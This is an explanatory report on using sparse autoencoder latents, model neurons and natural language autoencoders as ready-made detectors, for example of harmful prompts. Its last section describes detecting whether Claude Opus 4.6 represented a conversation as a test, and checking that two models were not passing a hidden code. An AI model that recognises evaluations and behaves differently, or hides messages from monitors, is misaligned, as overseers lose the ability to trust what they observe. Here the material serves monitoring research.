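All of these models have downloadable weights. OpenAI published a tool for browsing the latents of its GPT-4 dictionary, but outsiders cannot run the dictionary on their own texts because they don't have access to GPT-4's activations. Most dictionaries cover only one layer of one model, so someone who changes models has to find the latent again. The supply of new dictionaries may depend on a few organisations' priorities. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the Google DeepMind team that trained the largest set has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs.

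### Anthropic's early test of latents as classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether latents make better classifier inputs than raw activations. They trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a million latents. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included other synthetic prompts and a set called "human". The researchers described the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

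Pooling made a large difference. With max pooling, the latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts. On the human set, the 18-layer model did better with the last token alone than with max pooling. The researchers suspected that max pooling encourages overfitting because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

Latents had their clearest advantage on a test set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. The classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts, which suggests that the latents responded more to a prompt's content than to its form. However, the researchers had trained this dictionary on data heavily weighted towards biology, which also improved results elsewhere, so a general-purpose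 public dictionary might not do as well.

The latents also revealed a flaw in the training data. The classifier treated one latent, which fires on instructions for formatting academic publications, as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. This latent was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous, so the classifier had learned a quirk of how the prompts were generated. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human set.

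A probe on raw activations can learn the same shortcut, but the shortcut would be much harder to notice. Here the researchers could find it by looking at the texts that activated the most important latents.

The study still favours raw activations when accuracy is the main concern. They are simpler to use and slightly outperformed latents on the human set with Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. It did about as well as the classifiers trained on raw activations and latents, so the dictionary had not captured all the information about harmfulness.

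### Discovering properties instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have often tested SAEs on detection when they should have tested them on discovery. In detection, the user starts with a concept, such as happy tweets, and wants to find examples of it. Other methods do this well, and Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs performed worse than simpler classifiers in a comparison on 113 datasets. In discovery, the user doesn't yet know which concepts matter and wants to find them. For example, a researcher with thousands of headlines and their click rates might want to know what makes people click. A probe could predict the clicks, but it wouldn't produce a list of candidate reasons.

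Peng and colleagues describe a method for this from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. It also showed that, in one dataset, people comparing chatbot answers often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

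Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once a researcher has a description of a latent's concept, they can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the latent again. The check could still succeed if the latent had missed half of the relevant headlines, whereas a detector based on that latent would have a recall of 50%.

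The argument is convincing for research, but accepting it means giving up much of the original case for ready-made detectors. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates, so latents start at a disadvantage when the concept is known. They do not rule out better SAEs becoming competitive. For now, if their argument is right, it seems better to find an unexpected property with an SAE, then label examples of it and train a probe to detect it.

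### Splitting and absorption

The latents a user finds depend on the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small model. The smallest had a single latent that seemed to cover all base64, the next had three latents for it and the largest had many more. They call this feature splitting. Splitting helps a user who wants to make fine distinctions, but a user who wants to detect base64 in general may have to find and combine several latents from a larger dictionary.

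Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes it as a specialised latent taking over part of a broader property. In the French contract, for example, the latent for French legal text fires in place of the one for French. The broad latent can look accurate on typical French text and still miss whole categories of it. A random test set might contain too few contracts for anyone to notice the gap.

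More training data does not reliably solve absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on the full 500 million tokens.

Matryoshka training, used in Gemma Scope 2, may help more. It nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so that general latents have to remain useful alongside specialised ones. Google DeepMind says this fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. Users of existing dictionaries can combine related latents, as *Qwen-Scope* does when it flags a text if any of several latents fires. They can also use a latent's score before the threshold is applied, but this brings back some of the false positives the threshold was meant to remove.

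### Different latents from a new training run

If latents were the model's own basic units, two SAEs trained on the same model should find roughly the same ones. Ghosh and colleagues checked this by pairing each latent in an SAE trained on less data with one in an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a pair as a match only if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

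| Training tokens | BatchTopK matches | ReLU matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The BatchTopK SAEs differed much less in performance than in their latents. Even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token version in reconstruction and in the accuracy of its best single latent on labelled concepts. Two dictionaries can therefore be about equally useful even if they contain mostly different latents.

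These runs used different amounts of data, so the results don't isolate the effect of retraining alone. Paulo and Belrose isolated it on Llama 3 8B by changing only the random starting point, and found that 30% of latents were shared between runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports this figure and also cites evidence that the groups of directions are more stable than the individual latents. Agreement looks better on a looser measure, which compares when latents fire. Bricken and colleagues applied it to SAEs trained on two versions of their small model. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

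This is a serious objection to treating a dictionary as the definitive list of what a model represents. It matters less to someone who downloads one dictionary and keeps using it, because a latent that detects toxic text still works if another SAE fails to find it. But a retrained dictionary might have no equivalent latent, or one with a different boundary, so the user would have to select and test the detector again.

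### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan identified one cause of this instability. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens. Because of these massive activations, up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer can lie along a single direction. Many combinations of latents can reconstruct that direction equally well under the TopK rule, and each training run learns a different combination.

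The latents involved are only about 1% of the dictionary, but removing one can greatly disrupt the model's predictions, which makes it look important. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents in GPT-2 by this effect, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction quality. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along the dominant direction. The SAE failed to explain 33% of the variance in the other directions, which contain most of the content.

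Delisle and Tan's main fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Another option, which needs no retraining, is to leave out the latents that partly align with the dominant direction. These make up 0.7% to 4% of the active latents, and leaving them out raised the share to between 77.5% and 96%.

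This affects some public dictionaries more than others. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance is typically about twice as high outside the dominant direction as overall. For the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two figures are nearly the same. For Qwen-Scope, they differ by a factor of about 99, but filtering out the most extreme activations, as the Qwen team did during training, almost eliminates the gap.

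The fix makes little difference for detection. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, with and without the dominant direction. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. People who select latents with labelled examples can largely ignore massive activations. They are mainly a problem for people who choose latents by their effect on the model's output or choose dictionaries by the variance they explain.

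## The case for using the model's own neurons

A model's neurons stay fixed after training, so everyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B gets the same 458,752 of them, whereas the latents in a dictionary depend on its size, its training data and even its random starting point. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that neurons are already a network's legible building blocks, so researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them. If that is right, a user who wants a detector could look for a neuron that already responds to the property, without needing a dictionary or labels.

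### How a neuron works in a current transformer

The simple neuron described earlier computes one weighted sum of the residual stream. Neurons in Llama, Qwen and most other current open models compute two. If x is a token's residual stream after rescaling, then

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

The weights w_gate are the neuron's gate, w_up are its up-projection, and a is its activation. The neuron adds a × w_down to the residual stream. Because w_down is a fixed vector, the neuron's output always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign change.

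SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small ones, never below −0.28. The table shows the effect on the activation.

| Gate score g | Up score u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When g is clearly positive, the gate is open, so the activation can be large and takes its sign from u. The same neuron can therefore add w_down on one kind of text and subtract it on another. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and describes each separately.

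A detector should also treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If one token in a passage has an activation of 5.7 and another has −5.7, their average is 0, the same as for a passage in which the neuron never fires. Setting all values of one sign to zero before pooling avoids this.

For some neurons, negative activations are the important ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. It promotes the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A search limited to positive activations would miss what this neuron does.

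### Sparse probing

Earlier researchers also looked for detectors among single neurons, but they used labels to find them. Gurnee and colleagues, who found the French neuron in Pythia, called their method sparse probing because it trains a probe that can use only k neurons. A simple version ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, then fits a classifier on the top k.

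With k = 1, the probe is a single-neuron detector. Raising k shows how much the other neurons add. If a probe on one neuron has an F1 of 0.95 and a probe on 50 neurons has 0.96, one neuron is enough for detection, although others may carry the same information. If the F1 instead rises from 0.60 to 0.96, no single neuron is enough.

Gurnee and colleagues ran this search for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to properties of the wider context, such as the language of a passage. Early layers relied more on combinations of polysemantic neurons, like the three that together identify "social security". Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average. As models grew, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, some split into more specific properties, and others changed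 little.

Other results from 2023 were much less encouraging. Cammarata recalls that when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These findings helped move the field towards SAEs.

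### Are neurons as sparse as latents?

Part of the case for SAEs came from comparing their latents with the wrong baseline. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared latents with the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons. Each entry is a sum over every neuron in the layer, so there is little reason to expect it to mean anything on its own.

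They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should favour "are" over "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the units that contributed most, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then checked how much of the preference was left.

Using neurons instead of output entries reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With a more accurate estimate of each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's grammatical preference, which closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. This removes one reason for training a dictionary. However, the experiment shows only which neurons jointly produce a grammatical choice, not whether any one of them reliably detects plural subjects in new text.

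Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity across ordinary predictions instead of a single task. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few small MLPs, called experts, and one shared expert processes all tokens. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

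Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's strong activations matter most to the model and best fit a short description. This is a reason to use a high threshold when building a detector.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

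The group then applied this limit to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed for each token still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
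|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are a problem for explaining everything a model does with a token, but they matter less to someone who wants to read only one of the 286,000 neurons.

The inneratom-ai group also found that neurons inside experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. When the group replaced the router's groupings in two mixture-of-experts models with groupings from a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. A detector that uses a neuron in an expert also misses tokens that the router sends elsewhere, because the neuron has no activation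 on them.

### One main job per neuron

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, often with a few closely related minor uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata notes in a footnote that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. The footnote gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. Calling this one job is reasonable when describing the neuron, but a Titanic detector with a low threshold would also flag a lot of other text about maritime history.

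Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity as a neuron coming to respond to related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but the neuron still isn't a clean detector for home improvement, because its different triggers produce the same kind of signal.

The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for polysemanticity. When Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. This suggests that the original model's late layers were hard to interpret because of design flaws that researchers have since fixed, not because the model had too few neurons.

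According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, had concluded that the neuron was not responding to a shared visual trait. Even if the new reading is correct, the neuron would be no better at finding cats, and its single meaning would be one that few users would want to detect.

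### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Single neurons could cleanly detect individual features even if models store more features than they have dimensions. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that the overlap between features is mostly in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. Each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but they all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 entries, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

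Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than neurons. If each neuron had to serve several features, one would expect more active parts than neurons. Linsefors presents this as a current belief about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, not as an established result.

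Even without superposition, neurons might not be the right units, because a model could have clean features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on this point. For example, if French lies along (1, 1) and legal text along (1, −1), the model has only two features for two neurons, but each neuron's activation depends on both features. A probe could measure either feature independently of the other, which no single neuron could do.

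*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a result of this kind for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to interpret than explanations based on neurons. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that newer designs have cleaner neurons. The finding still shows that the answer can depend on the model, so users would have to check the one they plan to use.

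### The critics' main objections

Several researchers think people overestimate the essay's importance. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update.

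Cammarata concedes some of this, acknowledging that some people took the essay too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Potts's description is fairer when applied to the essay than to the later measurements by Tigges and colleagues. Even if Hilton's objection is right, neurons can be useful detectors, because one can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the model computes that response or uses thousands of such signals together.

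Another objection concerns the texts researchers use to judge neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) argues that explaining familiar text is a weak test, because interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody expected. The writer calls for tests on gibberish, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, strings that trigger strange behaviour, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

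A neuron may respond only to recipes in a sample of news and web pages because the sample contains nothing else that activates it. Similarly, a neuron that seemed to respond only to paper titles turned out to respond to section titles as well. This is a serious problem for detectors, because someone screening for malicious prompts will run the detector on the kind of text that an ordinary sample lacks.

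Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, answer the older charge that neurons are polysemantic by looking at what neurons write. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes a neuron's effect easier to interpret, but it is a weaker defence of neurons as detectors, because detection depends on what a neuron fires on. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes a single concept but fires on both hacking and the Bible.

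### Neurons as detectors without training

The most direct test of neurons as ready-made detectors is in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text without training a probe or dictionary, and without using labelled examples to choose the neurons.

A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using three kinds of information about each one: the passages that activate it most strongly, an automated description, and a readout of its output vector from a tool called the J-lens. Some automation is unavoidable, since Llama 3.1 8B has more than 900,000 poles to choose from, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

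The output readout can help when the activating passages are ambiguous. For example, two neurons might both fire on the word "kill", but one promotes words such as "process" and "terminal" while the other promotes words such as "murder" and "victim". Only the second is a promising detector of violence, though the two might look similar to someone who saw only a few of their activating passages. Shone and Dunlap found that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes readouts from different depths easier to compare.

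Users of some models don't have to write the neuron descriptions themselves. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Users of these descriptions avoid training only because someone else has done it, as with a public SAE dictionary. But errors in a neuron's description affect only the choice of detector, whereas an SAE also replaces the model's activations with an approximation.

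The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap therefore show that neurons can be useful when no labels are available. Keyword search is a weak baseline, since it flags "How can I kill a Python process?" and misses threats that don't contain the listed words. Similarity search is a stronger baseline. It typically compares the embedding of a passage with that of a query, so it can recognise a paraphrase, but it may also confuse a threat with a news report about one.

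It makes sense that trained classifiers would usually perform better, because harmful text is a broad category and labels show where its boundary lies. A classifier can also learn how to weight many neurons, while someone who selects neurons by their descriptions has to guess which ones cover the category and how to combine them.

A user who chooses a neuron without labels also needs a way to set the threshold without them. One solution is to run the neuron on ordinary text and pick a score that only 1 in 1,000 passages exceeds. This controls the number of alarms but doesn't measure recall. The user could estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged messages, but finding the harmful messages that the neuron missed would take much more work.

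Neurons may be the best choice in only a narrow range of situations. Probes can do well on easy tasks with a handful of positive examples, as Tyagi and Heimersheim found with spam. A user with no examples can ask a language model about each passage, though this takes more compute than reading neurons in a model that is already processing the text.

Neurons could also help a user collect the first labels. The user would run a few promising neurons over a large collection, label the highest-scoring passages, and train a probe on them. The probe could then correct the neurons' false alarms. It would be less likely to learn to detect harmful passages that the neurons all miss, so the training set should include positives from other sources where possible.

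This kind of search can find only what the descriptions mention. The automated description of the "John" neuron doesn't include the name John, so a user who searched for that name wouldn't find the neuron.

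## Does a feature detect what its name says?

Choosing a neuron or latent by its description means relying on a language model's guess about what activates it. That guess is usually based on a few passages that all activate the feature strongly. For the description to be a good name for a detector, it must also be accurate for texts that activate the feature weakly or not at all.

### How a feature gets its description

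Researchers run the model over a large collection of text and record the feature's activation on every token. They then give the passages with the highest activations to a second language model, which writes a short description of what the passages have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares this to how a person would label a neuron. Choi and colleagues refined the method for Llama's neurons by generating several descriptions from different subsets of the top passages and keeping the descriptions that scored best.

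The passages that activate a feature most strongly often fit several descriptions. Suppose a feature's top 20 passages are all contracts for hiring ships. "Ship-hire contracts", "legal contracts" and "formal documents" all fit, and we can't tell from these passages which is right because they don't include any contracts on which the feature doesn't activate.

Researchers use three main tests to score a description. In one, called simulation, a language model predicts the feature's activation on each token from the description alone, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. EleutherAI points out that this test favours broad descriptions. If a feature fires on the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

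In detection, another language model reads the description and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI's version mixes passages from across the range of activation strengths with random passages that don't activate the feature.

Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether those tokens activated the feature. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "hereby". The description "legal text" could do well in detection, since most passages with "hereby" are legal. It would do badly in fuzzing because it doesn't help the judge choose between "hereby" and the words around it.

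### When a description is too narrow or too broad

A description's precision is the share of the passages fitting the description that activate the feature. Its recall is the share of the passages activating the feature that fit the description. The table shows two invented features, both described as "legal contracts", on the same 10,000 passages, 100 of which are contracts.

| What activates the feature | Contracts: active | Contracts: silent | Other texts: active | Other texts: silent |
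|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most contracts and many recipes | 90 | 10 | 210 | 9,690 |
| Ship-hire contracts only | 10 | 90 | 0 | 9,900 |

The description has high precision (90/100, or 0.90) but low recall (90/300, or 0.30) for the feature that also fires on recipes. For the ship-hire feature, its precision is 0.10 and its recall is 1.

The two measures switch roles when someone uses the feature to detect contracts. The recipe feature finds 90% of the contracts, but 70% of what it flags is something else. Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem with their paper-title neuron. The ship-hire feature flags only contracts, but it misses 90% of them.

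A detection test against random text catches only one of these failures. Suppose half the test passages activate the feature, half are random passages that don't, and the judge applies the description perfectly. For the recipe feature, the judge recognises only 30% of the activating passages, so its accuracy is about 65%. For the ship-hire feature, it recognises all of the activating passages and wrongly picks fewer than 1% of the others, because contracts are rare in random text. The judge's accuracy is then 99.5%, even though the description is wrong about nine contracts in ten.

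If the non-activating passages were all contracts, the judge's accuracy for the ship-hire feature would fall to 50%, no better than guessing. Passages that resemble the activating texts or fit the description, but don't activate the feature, are called hard negatives.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire report some of the strongest results for automated descriptions. Their research agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them, which should help rule out descriptions that fit only the passages where a neuron fires most strongly. A judge given the descriptions was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the comparison passages were random text.

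This is good evidence that the descriptions are related to what activates the neurons. But as the ship-hire example shows, a judge can score above 95% with a description that would make a very poor detector. For a neuron described as responding to threats of violence, hard negatives might include crime reports, film plots and instructions for killing a Python process. A random sample of text would contain few of these, but a moderation system would often have to classify them.

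The simulation result is harder to achieve with a vague description. The researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a language model had simulated from the description, token by token. In the range of strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage. This test gives most weight to the tokens where the neuron matters most to the model, but a detector's user cares about every false alarm, including those on tokens where the neuron has little effect.

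In a third test, a language model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that strongly activates the neurons, but not that they capture everything that does. One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes, so a description that mentioned only Colorado could be enough to write texts that strongly activate it.

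*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, that a neuron should activate on all texts that refer to the named concept and on no others. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's description. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. On this scale, the 95% result is moderate evidence.

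### Naming a neuron by its output

Some descriptions cover what activates a feature, and others cover what the feature makes the model more likely to write. The two can differ greatly. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the name "John" in prompts about both hacking and the Bible, but its automated description doesn't mention the name.

The description isn't necessarily wrong, because it concerns when the neuron activates. A prompt can ask who wrote the fourth Gospel without containing the name John. If someone named the neuron "John" after its output and used it to search for people called John, they would find passages where the model is about to produce the name, along with anything else that activates the neuron. A neuron's output can suggest candidates for a detector, but the detector's name has to match the inputs that activate it.

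### One description for many features

A search by description can return dozens of features with the same name. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured this on 722 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. They used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents across 18 layers.

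McCann also expressed the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents (2^2.85).

Some of these collisions are harmless. If several latents detect plural nouns reliably, a user can pick any of them. But in their notes, the labellers link some of the "plural nouns" latents to algebra, to science and code, or mainly to the objects of prepositions. This is a more serious problem, because a latent that fires only on plural nouns in algebra detects far less than its name covers, as the ship-hire feature does.

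Collisions may be less common in a whole dictionary than in this collection, which contains many latents for closely related points of grammar. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide at least as often as the human-written ones here, but hasn't tested this.

Ordinary detection scores can't reveal collisions because the test never compares a feature with its neighbours. McCann proposes a discrimination score that does:

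1. Find the features that fire on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect texts that activate the original feature but not the neighbour, and texts that activate the neighbour but not the original feature.
3. Give the judge the original feature's description and count how often it rates a text from the first group above one from the second.

If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, computing the score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score.

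As an alternative that takes less work, McCann proposes dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the description. This seems too crude for choosing detectors, because an accurate "plural nouns" latent would lose 99% of its score if 100 others had the same label.

### Random networks can score well too

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high description scores depend on the model having learned anything. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors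 that represent each input token.

In a control, the trained model received new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different representation every time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and then acted as the judge in a fuzzing test.

For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For small models such as Pythia 70M, however, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks.

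A random network can have describable features because it still gives each word a consistent representation. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, the random networks' latents tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. If a latent fires only on "stop", a language model can easily describe it and a judge can easily predict when it fires. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they track meaning more than individual words. The random networks showed no such change with depth.

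The experiment shows that an average description score can't distinguish a feature that tracks a topic from one that tracks a word. This matters for detectors because a keyword search can find a word like "stop" with far less computation. The experiment doesn't show that the trained model's descriptions are wrong. McCann also cites Korznikov and colleagues, whose random baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability scores, so training the SAE may contribute less to these scores than one would expect.

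One way to check whether a feature detects what its name says is to change the words of a text while keeping its meaning, and to put the original words into unrelated text. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention both kinds of test for latents that supposedly track reasoning. They also note that the right control depends on the feature's name. A feature described as detecting threats should still activate when a threat is reworded, which isn't required of a feature for the word "kill".

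### Natural language autoencoders

Instead of naming features one at a time, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a whole activation into a few short passages of text. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

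‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. An SAE minimises a similar error, but it rebuilds the activation from a fixed list of directions, whereas here the intermediate step can be any text.

The reconstruction error doesn't penalise explanations for being unreadable or false. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions then explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the two models were probably not relying on a hidden code.

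The method can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

Individual claims in the explanations are less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

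A natural language autoencoder also doesn't provide a fixed neuron or direction for a user to threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to build a detector on top of it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript, had a language model grade each explanation, and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

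Sampling tokens can also miss a signal. In one test scenario, this method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom fell near the relevant passage. The researchers consider explaining every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each explanation is about 500 tokens long, whereas a probe needs only a weighted sum at each token.

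For now, these explanations are more useful for suggesting what to detect than for detecting it. The researchers suggest that the reconstructor could eventually learn to produce probes directly from descriptions. A user could then get a direction from a name, instead of searching for a feature whose name seems right. They have used the reconstructor to produce directions that change a model's behaviour, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that such directions aren't necessarily good for detection.

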